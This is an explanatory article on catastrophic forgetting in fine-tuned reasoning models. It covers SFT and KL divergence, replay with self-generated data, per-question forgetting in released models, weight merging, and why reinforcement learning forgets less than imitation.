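# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned reasoning models, and mixing in the model's own outputs to prevent it

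## What it means for a reasoning model to forget, and what is mixed in

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a neural network's earlier abilities after training on something new. In language models it occurs during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on several thousand medical examples and find that it has become better at medicine but worse at mathematics, which none of the examples covered.

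Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. Fine-tuning can damage this ability along with others. One remedy, which requires only the model itself, is to have the original model generate text before training starts and mix that text into the new data. The original model here is the model before fine-tuning, which practitioners often call the base model.

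### Training a reasoning model

The first stage is pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting pretrained-only model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, for example, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Instruction training corrects this with examples of requests and good responses. A strong modern recipe uses around a million of them.

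Developers then teach the model long reasoning through reinforcement learning, imitation, or both. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training raises the probability of the attempts that end correctly. In imitation, a student model learns to reproduce traces written by a teacher model that has already been through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, combined the two methods. As Lambert describes it, DeepSeek began with imitation, using more than 100,000 reasoning samples from an earlier experimental model, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It next selected about 800,000 good responses, roughly three quarters of them reasoning, for another round of imitation, and finished with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. R1-Distill-Llama-8B,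 which appears in more than one of the experiments below, is a smaller Llama model that learned from R1's traces.

Imitation of this sort is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and it is also how most people adapt a finished model. Take one short example. The request is "What is 7 times 8?" and the response has three tokens: "56", a full stop, and a marker that ends the text. Say the model currently gives "56" a probability of 0.5, the full stop after it 0.8, and the end marker 0.9. The cross-entropy loss adds up the negative logarithms:

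L = −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 ≈ 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 ≈ 1.02

Training software usually divides by the number of tokens, which gives 0.34 here, and then shifts the weights so that the three probabilities rise. In general, for a request x and a response y, the loss is L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), where θ is the weights and the sum covers only the response tokens. Lambert notes that trainers mask out the request so that the model does not learn to write users' questions. If the response contains a reasoning trace, the sum also includes every token of the trace, and there may be thousands.

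This formula has no term for any other question. The model uses the same weights for this question and for French, so an update that lowers the value from 1.02 to 0.5 could also ruin the model's French. The formula would give the same 0.5 if the French were unharmed.

Many experiments leave the original weights fixed and train a small add-on, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two narrow matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, an add-on of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. LoRA reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because training still changes BA and therefore the model's output. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, note that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less.

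### Measuring the loss

Forgetting is how much a model's score drops after fine-tuning on abilities that the new data does not target. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured this drop on six unrelated benchmarks after training a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. How large a drop must be to count as "catastrophic" is a subjective judgment.

Eight tests recur in the experiments.

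| Test | What it contains |
|---|---|
| AIME | A yearly American competition for strong school mathematicians, 30 problems across two papers, each with a whole number as its answer |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems, 1,319 in the test set |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
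| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems with their release dates |
| OJBench | 232 harder programming problems from national and university competitions |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects |
| IFEval | Requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words |

The programming test *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and dates them so that a tester can leave out anything published before a model's training data ends. Scores from different date windows are therefore not directly comparable. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the other programming test, takes problems from China's national olympiad and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. It counts a program as correct only if it passes every test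 case, of which there are about 32 per problem on average. In that paper, Qwen3-32B solved about 15% of the problems on its first attempt in Python, so further training could lower its score by at most about 15 points.

Chance is a bigger problem. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points in a single attempt at the test, so researchers usually average over many attempts. But repeating the test does not remove the randomness of training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. That 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret. It may be unusually wide, because one of the three runs went wrong, but a three-point loss from a single training run is still weak evidence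 of forgetting.

### Three readings of a lower score

Even when a drop in score is well outside the noise, its cause is unclear. The model may have lost the knowledge, it may still have the ability but not use it, or it may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not accept.

Researchers can test whether a model has lost knowledge by trying to recover it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then briefly trained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Learning one person's birthday doesn't teach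 the model another's, so any correct answers had to come from knowledge it still stored. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when this retraining started from the model at step 150, and to 96% when it started from the model at the end of training. Almost all of the apparent loss was a loss of access to stored knowledge, which the researchers call spurious forgetting.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026) gives one account of how this can happen. It treats each fact as a key (the person) that retrieves a value (the answer). The keys are similar because sentences about people are similar. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the first training steps push the internal state of every person, old and new, in the same direction. The new answers then outrank the old ones, even though the old answers' order among themselves hardly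 changes. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shared push makes it harder to tell people apart, because the network rescales its internal states to a fixed length and a large shared component shrinks the part that differs between people. Further training reverses the push, and recall of the old facts partly returns without any of them reappearing in the data.

Beneath the common shift, a slower drift that differs from fact to fact keeps accumulating, and this drift lasts. The researchers trained a Transformer (the standard design for language models) on invented biographies, and when they subtracted the common shift, the sudden collapse disappeared. Both studies are about recalling facts, so applying their results to a habit of reasoning takes some extrapolation.

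There is more direct evidence of unused abilities in reasoning models. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers that contained no reasoning trace. Afterwards the model scored 80% on GSM8K and wrote a proper trace for only 60% of the questions. It answered 98% of those correctly, which implies that it got only about half of the others right. The questions for which it still wrote a trace may have been easier, so the 98% does not prove that the ability survived intact.

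*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives a cleaner demonstration that a model can score worse without having lost anything, because the weights did not change between the two measurements. The paper tested the open model Tülu 3 on 1,500 logic questions reformatted to look like the data-extraction exercises from the model's training. The answers became 70% shorter, often a single word, and accuracy dropped by 14%.

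Sometimes the model starts reasoning and fails to stop. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model lost 20.5 points on average during SFT, which the developers attributed to faulty reasoning behaviour. A later round of training on preferred and rejected answers recovered 10.2 of those points, while the share of responses that never closed the reasoning block fell from 24.4% to 11.6%. This is consistent with the developers' explanation for about half of the loss, but the other half remains unexplained. The same round also created a new problem, because it favoured longer responses and the test required only a letter.

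Answer format alone can explain a surprising score. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 before fine-tuning, even though spot checks showed sound reasoning and correct results. It scored so low only because it did not consistently end with the "ANSWER:" line that a program used to read most of the scores. The remedy was to have another language model find the answer.

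*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such an effect contributed to a gain. After reinforcement learning, the model's score on MATH rose by about 35 points. The share of responses that put the final answer in a box, as the scoring expects, rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among the boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The change in boxing accounts for 95% of the gain. A fine-tuning run that reversed this change would lower the score by about as much, which could be mistaken for a loss of mathematical ability. However, Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed responses, some of which may also have been wrong or unfinished.

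### KL divergence

Benchmarks cover only the abilities that somebody thought to test. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) looks at the model's probabilities directly and measures how far one distribution lies from another. For an original model P and a new model Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Imagine a point in a text where only two next tokens are possible. The original model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 and 0.5. Then

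KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the two models in this example changes the result to 0.51, and because the order affects the value, KL divergence is not strictly a distance. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so in practice one samples many responses from P and averages their log-probability under P minus their log-probability under Q.

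Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task alone, predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. But the divergence also increases with changes that don't affect ability, such as writing "so" where the original model wrote "therefore". Mixing in text the original model wrote penalises this divergence during training. Bansal and Sanghavi prove this, and the section on medical training works through it.

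### What trainers can add to the new data

The idea of adding old material to new is much older than language models. McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, followed by Ratcliff in 1990 and French in 1999. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to prevent it by penalising changes to a network's weights. Experience replay, which Rolnick and colleagues applied to forgetting in 2019, keeps some of the earlier training data and reuses it in later training. Other researchers in those years had no old data to keep, so they trained a second network to generate imitations of it for an image classifier. A language model doesn't need a second network for this because it can generate the text itself.

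Strictly speaking, replay means examples from data the model has already trained on, but people use the word loosely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept 5,211 English rows in their Greek training data and call them replay, but the rows came from the corpus of an earlier Greek model, while the models they fine-tuned came from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

In most cases, they had little choice. Companies often release a model's weights for anyone to download and modify but keep the training data private. Bansal and Sanghavi call this "open weights but not open data". Of the 26 notable reasoning models from 2025 in Lambert's table, 24 have public weights, and 14 of those 24, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, have closed data. Where a company does release its data, the pretraining portion is ordinary text from the web and elsewhere, and replaying it would not obviously preserve a model's ability to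 reason at length.

A common substitute is text from another model, usually a stronger one. This text is plentiful and may well be more accurate than anything the original model would write, but it also reflects the other model's habits. The style of its reasoning can matter a lot, as the chat answers will show.

The remaining options all use self-generated data, which is text that the original model writes for its own later training. In the hospital's case, the original model could answer the medical questions itself. Its answers can replace the supplied ones, provided somebody checks that they are right, or be used alongside them. Bansal and Sanghavi object to using both, because the model then trains on two different responses to the same question.

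Another option is to have the original model answer general questions unrelated to medicine, such as mathematics problems and everyday requests from a public collection. The training data then contains complete reasoning traces in the model's own style. However, someone has to choose the questions, and the model may still forget abilities that none of them require.

Bansal and Sanghavi avoid the choice by giving the model an empty prompt, containing only the beginning-of-text token, and letting it generate freely. Given this prompt, R1-Distill-Llama-8B produces rambling deliberation and repeatedly writes "Wait", much as it does when solving a problem.

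In all these variants, the original model generates its text once, before training begins. On-policy data, by contrast, comes from the model as it is at that moment in training, so it has to be regenerated constantly. The trainers still have to choose the mixing ratio, which is the amount of self-generated data relative to new examples. They also have to allow time for generation, because a model produces text one token at a time and a large set of long reasoning traces can take a while.

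## How much released models forget, measured question by question

A released language model has been through several rounds of training since pretraining, and each round could have damaged what the model learned earlier. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in almost 30 pairs of publicly released models, where each pair is the same model before and after a stage of training. The tests cover about 100 subjects and skills, from astronomy to formal logic, and most are multiple choice. Every pair showed some loss, though usually less than earlier research on forgetting had suggested.

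### Counting the questions that change

Most studies compare average scores, which can miss a lot. A model may forget some answers and learn others, and if the numbers match, the average doesn't move. Harmon and colleagues therefore follow each question individually. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions before and after training, with these invented results:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
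|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model scores 70% both times, but it now gets 12 questions wrong that it used to get right, which counts as forgetting. It also gets 12 right that it used to get wrong, which the paper calls backward transfer. These gains don't make up for the forgetting if a user relied on one of the lost answers.

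Some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, a guess is wrong three times in four, so 30 wrong answers imply about 40 guesses, of which 10 happened to be right. The model therefore knew 60 answers. In general, if a is the accuracy, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a)/(k − 1). The expected forgetting by chance is then the lucky share before training times the share wrong afterwards:

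F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after) = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

Subtracting this from the 12% leaves 9% forgotten, and the same calculation reduces the gains to 9%. Negative results count as zero. This model could have forgotten at most 60%, the share it knew.

The correction is probably too small. It assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely than any other answer to be wrong after training, but a model that guessed at a question before training will often still be guessing afterwards. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the model knew the same 60 answers both times and guessed at the other 40. Then 40 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5 questions would go from right to wrong by chance. The formula would subtract only 3, leaving 4.5% apparent forgetting when the model had forgotten nothing. Real models don't guess uniformly, so the actual error may be smaller.

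As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran each test at least three times and recalculated forgetting using only the questions on which two runs agreed. The overall pattern stayed the same. Comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages, and a loss of a few percent may be mostly noise.

### What each kind of training cost

The table gives the main results as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of weights.

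| Training stage | Model after training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained-only model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, 7B to 32B | 3.9–7.7 | 6.2–9.1 |
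| | LIMO 32B, two versions | 2.6–3.0 | 5.8–6.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker-7B | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| | OpenThinker2-32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| | OpenCodeReasoner, 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. By this standard, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, much of which would not have shown in an average score. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 69.7% before instruction tuning and 71.3% after it, with 8.0% forgetting and 8.9% gains. The gains were largest in mathematics. Some of the gains probably reflect better use of existing knowledge, because a model that has only been pretrained often needs a carefully written prompt to answer properly.

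Reasoning training from a pretrained-only model caused similar losses and larger gains. On mathematics problems without answer options, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 49.2% and lost 0.6%, but the pretrained-only Llama had solved only 3.7% of them, so there were few correct answers to lose. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is the exception in this group. Its answers often ignored the required format and sometimes turned into random multilingual text. Its losses shrank when the researchers used another language model to extract the answers.

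Instruction-tuned models trained on little data, about a thousand examples or fewer for s1.1 and LIMO, lost little and gained little outside mathematics. Results with large datasets vary widely, and no single factor explains them. The most plausible explanation is breadth of data, since the OpenThinker models learned from a mixture of subjects, while the OpenCodeReasoner models learned only from code and forgot more. Some of that loss comes from formatting, because the OpenCodeReasoner models would give a number when asked for an option's letter, or put the answer inside a Python program.

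The largest loss came from OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned only on mathematics. It forgot 28.8% of all answers, and the share it knew fell from 54.5% to 21.1%, a drop most people would call catastrophic. The paper lists it as starting from an instruction-tuned model, but its starting scores are those of the pretrained-only Llama 3.1.

Only one of the pairs started from a model that could already reason at length. That model was QwQ-32B, which INTELLECT-2's developers trained further with reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. Even its mathematics scores barely rose, so the training had probably changed very little. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about fine-tuning a finished reasoning model on a new subject, which is the hospital's situation.

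The paper's group labels are only a rough guide to which subjects models forget most. The "culture" group usually had the most forgetting, with 25.3% in Llama 3.1's instruction tuning and 29.0% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But it contains only two tests, one on whether sentences about sport are plausible and one on recommending films. The "knowledge" group, which also had heavy forgetting in several models, includes a test of counting objects.

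The prompts may also have contributed. Pretrained-only models received worked examples with each question, while later models did not. Examples should help most with unusual tasks, such as judging sentences about sport. When neither model in a pair received examples, the losses on culture were generally smaller but did not disappear. The 7-billion-weight s1.1 lost 12.1% on culture, compared with 7.7% overall.

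Larger models tended to forget less. In the s1.1 family, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion weights to 3.9% at 32 billion, and in Qwen2.5's instruction tuning it fell from 8.5% at 3 billion to 6.7% at 32 billion. Further pretraining on code showed no such trend, with forgetting of 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% as size increased. Harmon and colleagues also found no consistent difference in forgetting between imitation and reinforcement learning, though experiments that train models both ways on the same tasks test this better.

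### Averaging the old and new weights

A cheap way to try to recover lost abilities is model merging, which averages the weights of the old and new models:

θ_merged = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_new

Merging a fine-tuned model with the model it came from requires no data and no further training, and it worked for one of the three models that Harmon and colleagues tried. They merged OpenThinker-7B with its original Qwen2.5 model, using 80% Qwen2.5 weights, and tested the result on MMLU. Relative to the Qwen2.5 model, the merged model forgot 3.6% and gained 4.6%, and it scored slightly higher than either of the two models. However, MMLU doesn't test competition mathematics, so this result doesn't show how much of OpenThinker's new ability survived.

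Merging OpenThinker3-7B with its predecessor made performance much worse. The merged model forgot between 26% and 34% relative to the predecessor, depending on α, and often repeated words or numbers without reaching an answer. Merging Qwen2.5-Coder with the general model it was built from also made performance worse.

The likely reason is how far training had moved the weights. Relative to the size of the original weights, the change was 1.8% for OpenThinker, just over 20% for OpenThinker3, and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Averaging two distant sets of weights may not produce a working model. Harmon and colleagues also note that they merged only two models at a time, while earlier work often merged eight or more.

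These distances do not predict forgetting, however. OpenThinker3 moved more than ten times as far as OpenThinker but forgot less, 8.4% against 12.6%. KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities move, may predict forgetting better.

### Scores that fall and then recover

Released models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one forgets less than another. OpenThinker2 forgot much less than OpenThinker, but it is also more than four times as large and learned from different data. Developers also choose which version to release, presumably after testing several, so released models may well forget less than a typical fine-tuned model. Finally, comparing the first and last versions doesn't show what happened in between.

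In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the length of training and held the rest fixed to measure its effect. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces from a larger Qwen model, keeping only traces that led to correct answers. One pass through the data took 80 training steps, and the full run made eight passes. The scores below are percentages averaged over three runs with different random seeds, and the last column gives the average length of an answer on GPQA-Diamond.

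| Training steps | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

After 20 steps, the model had lost more than half of its programming score and almost half of its instruction-following score. This drop is far larger than the differences between seeds. By the end of training, the model scored higher than at the start on all four tests, including three unrelated to the mathematics it was learning.

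The last column suggests this happened because, early in training, the model had learned to imitate the length of the traces but not their method. Its answers averaged 23,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many probably hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. In an example Ren and colleagues give from step 40, the model repeatedly writes that its approach to a geometry problem has failed, but keeps going until it hits the limit. The finished model makes an arithmetic error on the same problem, finds it by trying a second method, and corrects it. Part of the early loss is therefore a failure to stop, like the unclosed reasoning blocks in *CantoneseLLM v2*, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model had lost any knowledge.

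Researchers who stop training early could mistake this dip for lasting damage. In a separate run with a lower learning rate, which makes smaller changes to the weights at each step, the instruction-following score on IFEval was still 41.6% after two full passes through the data, about 23 points below the start. Mixing experiments have the same problem, because if one run has passed its dip and the other has not, some of the difference between their scores is due only to timing. Testing at several points during training and reporting answer lengths would reveal this.

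However, a practitioner who deploys the model after one or two passes is still left with the loss, even if further training might have reversed it. A finished reasoning model also may not recover in the same way. Ren and colleagues started from pretrained-only models because they wanted to study how new abilities spread to other subjects separately from how old ones survive.

Longer training doesn't always restore a model's original scores. The smallest of the four Qwen3 models that Ren and colleagues trained, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from 58.9% to 42.9% on MATH-500, then recovered only to 56.2%. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B recovered in mathematics and programming, but its IFEval score ended at 42.3%, down from 55.2%. Data quality also matters. When the researchers trained the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, its LiveCodeBench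 score ended at 20.4%, 17 points below the start.

Training for too long can also lower scores. In one run that held the learning rate at twice its usual value for 16 passes, the LiveCodeBench score recovered to 51.3% at step 320, then fell to 30.9% by the end.

The standard eight-pass run did lasting damage to the model's refusal of harmful requests. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the 300 harmful requests in a safety test. After 640 steps of training on mathematics, when its other scores had recovered, it fully complied with 53.7%.

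## The same tasks taught by imitation and by reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning by using each method to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the same three tasks: mathematics, chemistry and tool use.

SFT requires complete responses to copy, but the mathematics problems came only with final answers. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write up to 16 responses to each problem and kept one that reached the right answer. This gave them responses for 96% of the problems. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry responses.

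For reinforcement learning, the model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a program scored each response 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each response's score with the average for its group. If 16 of the 64 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right response gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes responses with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

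A run that learns more of the new task usually forgets more too, so comparing one run of each method would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples per update), and numbers of passes through the data. For each method, they looked for the best score on the six unrelated benchmarks at each level of new-task performance.

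The reinforcement learning runs learned the new tasks with almost no loss on the old benchmarks, while the SFT runs lost more the more they learned. The trade-off was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop. Using a larger model didn't help much. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models of 7 and 14 billion weights.

### A toy task with many right answers

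Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task to find out what governs forgetting, because they needed far more runs than are practical with a language model. A three-layer network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Like most requests to a language model, the task has many correct responses, and training can lead to any of them. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting is the drop in its clothing score after further training on digits alone.

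SFT requires someone to choose the labels. In one version, the researchers labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, they randomly labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. With reinforcement learning, they rewarded any label of the right parity.

Across about 500 trained networks per method, forgetting followed the same curve for SFT and reinforcement learning when plotted against the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit pictures. This curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. In the language models, the fit with KL divergence was looser, accounting for 71% of the variation.

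If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels are close to what the model would have said. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the toy task. For each picture, they calculated the label distribution closest to the original network's among those that give only correct labels, and drew the SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also used SFT to train a network on labels from one already trained by reinforcement learning, and the two performed equally well on both digits and clothing. They did not repeat either test in a language model.

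### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Suppose the original network sees a 4 and gives the label "4" a probability of 0.4, "0" a probability of 0.1 and "1" a probability of 0.5. Sampling from the network and keeping only correct labels leaves "4" at 0.8 and "0" at 0.2. The network still prefers "4" to "0" by four to one. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

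A network taught to label every even digit "0" is also always correct, but the divergence is then ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct samples gives the smallest divergence of any distribution that makes no mistakes.

Reinforcement learning repeats this step many times, each time sampling from the slightly changed model. Under idealised conditions, the process ends at the error-free distribution closest to the starting point. Real neural networks generally don't meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

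### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, explain the difference by the direction of the KL divergence, which here compares the model with an ideal distribution of responses rather than with its original version. Forward KL averages over the ideal responses, so it is large if the model gives a low probability to a response that is common in the ideal distribution. Reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, so it is large if the model often writes a response that is rare in the ideal distribution. If the ideal distribution splits evenly between two responses and the model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL is 1.61 nats and reverse KL is only 0.64, because reverse KL barely penalises the low probability of the second response.

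SFT minimises forward KL, since its loss equals forward KL plus a constant. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model minimises reverse KL. This would suggest that reinforcement learning forgets more, because forward KL forces a model to cover everything in the ideal distribution, while reverse KL lets it drop an old ability and concentrate on the new one.

Chen and colleagues reproduced that expectation in a simulation, then obtained the opposite result. They represented abilities as hills of probability along a line, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model began as a single hill over the old knowledge, it had to stretch or move to reach the new task. By the time it had gained 0.9 of the new hill, it had lost 0.64 of the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

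Chen and colleagues then gave the model a smaller, spare hill between the old hill and the new task. Forward KL took probability away from the old hill and lost 0.12 of it. Reverse KL moved the spare hill to the new task and left the old one nearly intact. They argue that a language model is more like the model with a spare hill because it already has many separate abilities. But when they moved the new task further from the spare hill, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect less against forgetting when a task is very unlike anything the model can already do.

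Their results with real models are consistent with those of *RL's Razor*. The table shows the change on the new task and the average drop on the other tasks, which include mathematics and two safety tests, in percentage points. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given list of numbers. A larger Llama model wrote the SFT responses, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

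| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL divergence penalty left the results about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty was not the reason for the small losses.

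### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. A straight line through their results would account for 27% of the variation, far below the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues report for a curve.

Much of the disagreement comes from pooling different tasks. The 0.52 correlation can be reproduced from the 18 results that Chen and colleagues list for their two smallest models. In those results, the divergence after SFT was between 3 and 61 nats on IFEval and MMLU and around 800 to 1,250 on Countdown, but Countdown didn't cause correspondingly more forgetting. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though these values are rough because each is based on six points.

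However, most of that correlation comes from the gap between reinforcement learning, where KL divergence and forgetting are both low, and SFT, where both are high. Chen and colleagues ran SFT in two ways, once on the larger model's responses and once on the original model's own. The run with the larger divergence caused more forgetting in only two of six comparisons. KL divergence on the new task can therefore identify runs that cause little forgetting, but it is poor at ranking the more damaging ones.

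There is also no proof that divergence on the new task should predict forgetting. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on a test, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot change by more than √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence measured on that test's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 0.2, and 0.5 nats or more allows any change. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that staying close to the old model on new-task prompts prevents forgetting only if the new and old data are similar enough. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a shift on the new task disrupts old abilities.

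Still, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports the same pattern in models fine-tuned on GSM8K, which scored lower on safety and helpfulness the further they had moved from the original model, though larger models kept higher scores.

### Are wrong answers what protects the model?

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in another way, since it also trains on wrong answers by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, the view that these negative examples protect old abilities. They tested it on the chemistry questions with four methods:

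| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current samples | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Answers from outside | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce samples responses from the model being trained and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO trains on pairs of correct and wrong responses written by other models. How much the model forgot depended on whether it wrote the responses itself, and including wrong responses made little difference.

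In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues explain the result differently. If a model fails a question on every attempt, all its responses get the same score, so GRPO gives them zero weight and the question has no effect. Training therefore concentrates on questions the model can already sometimes answer. The chemistry experiment can't rule this out, because a question the model always fails has no effect under 1–0 Reinforce either.

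Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence against it. They had the original model answer each question five times, kept the correct answers, and ran SFT on those. Every example was within the model's ability, yet forgetting was severe. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-weight Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on the larger model's answers.

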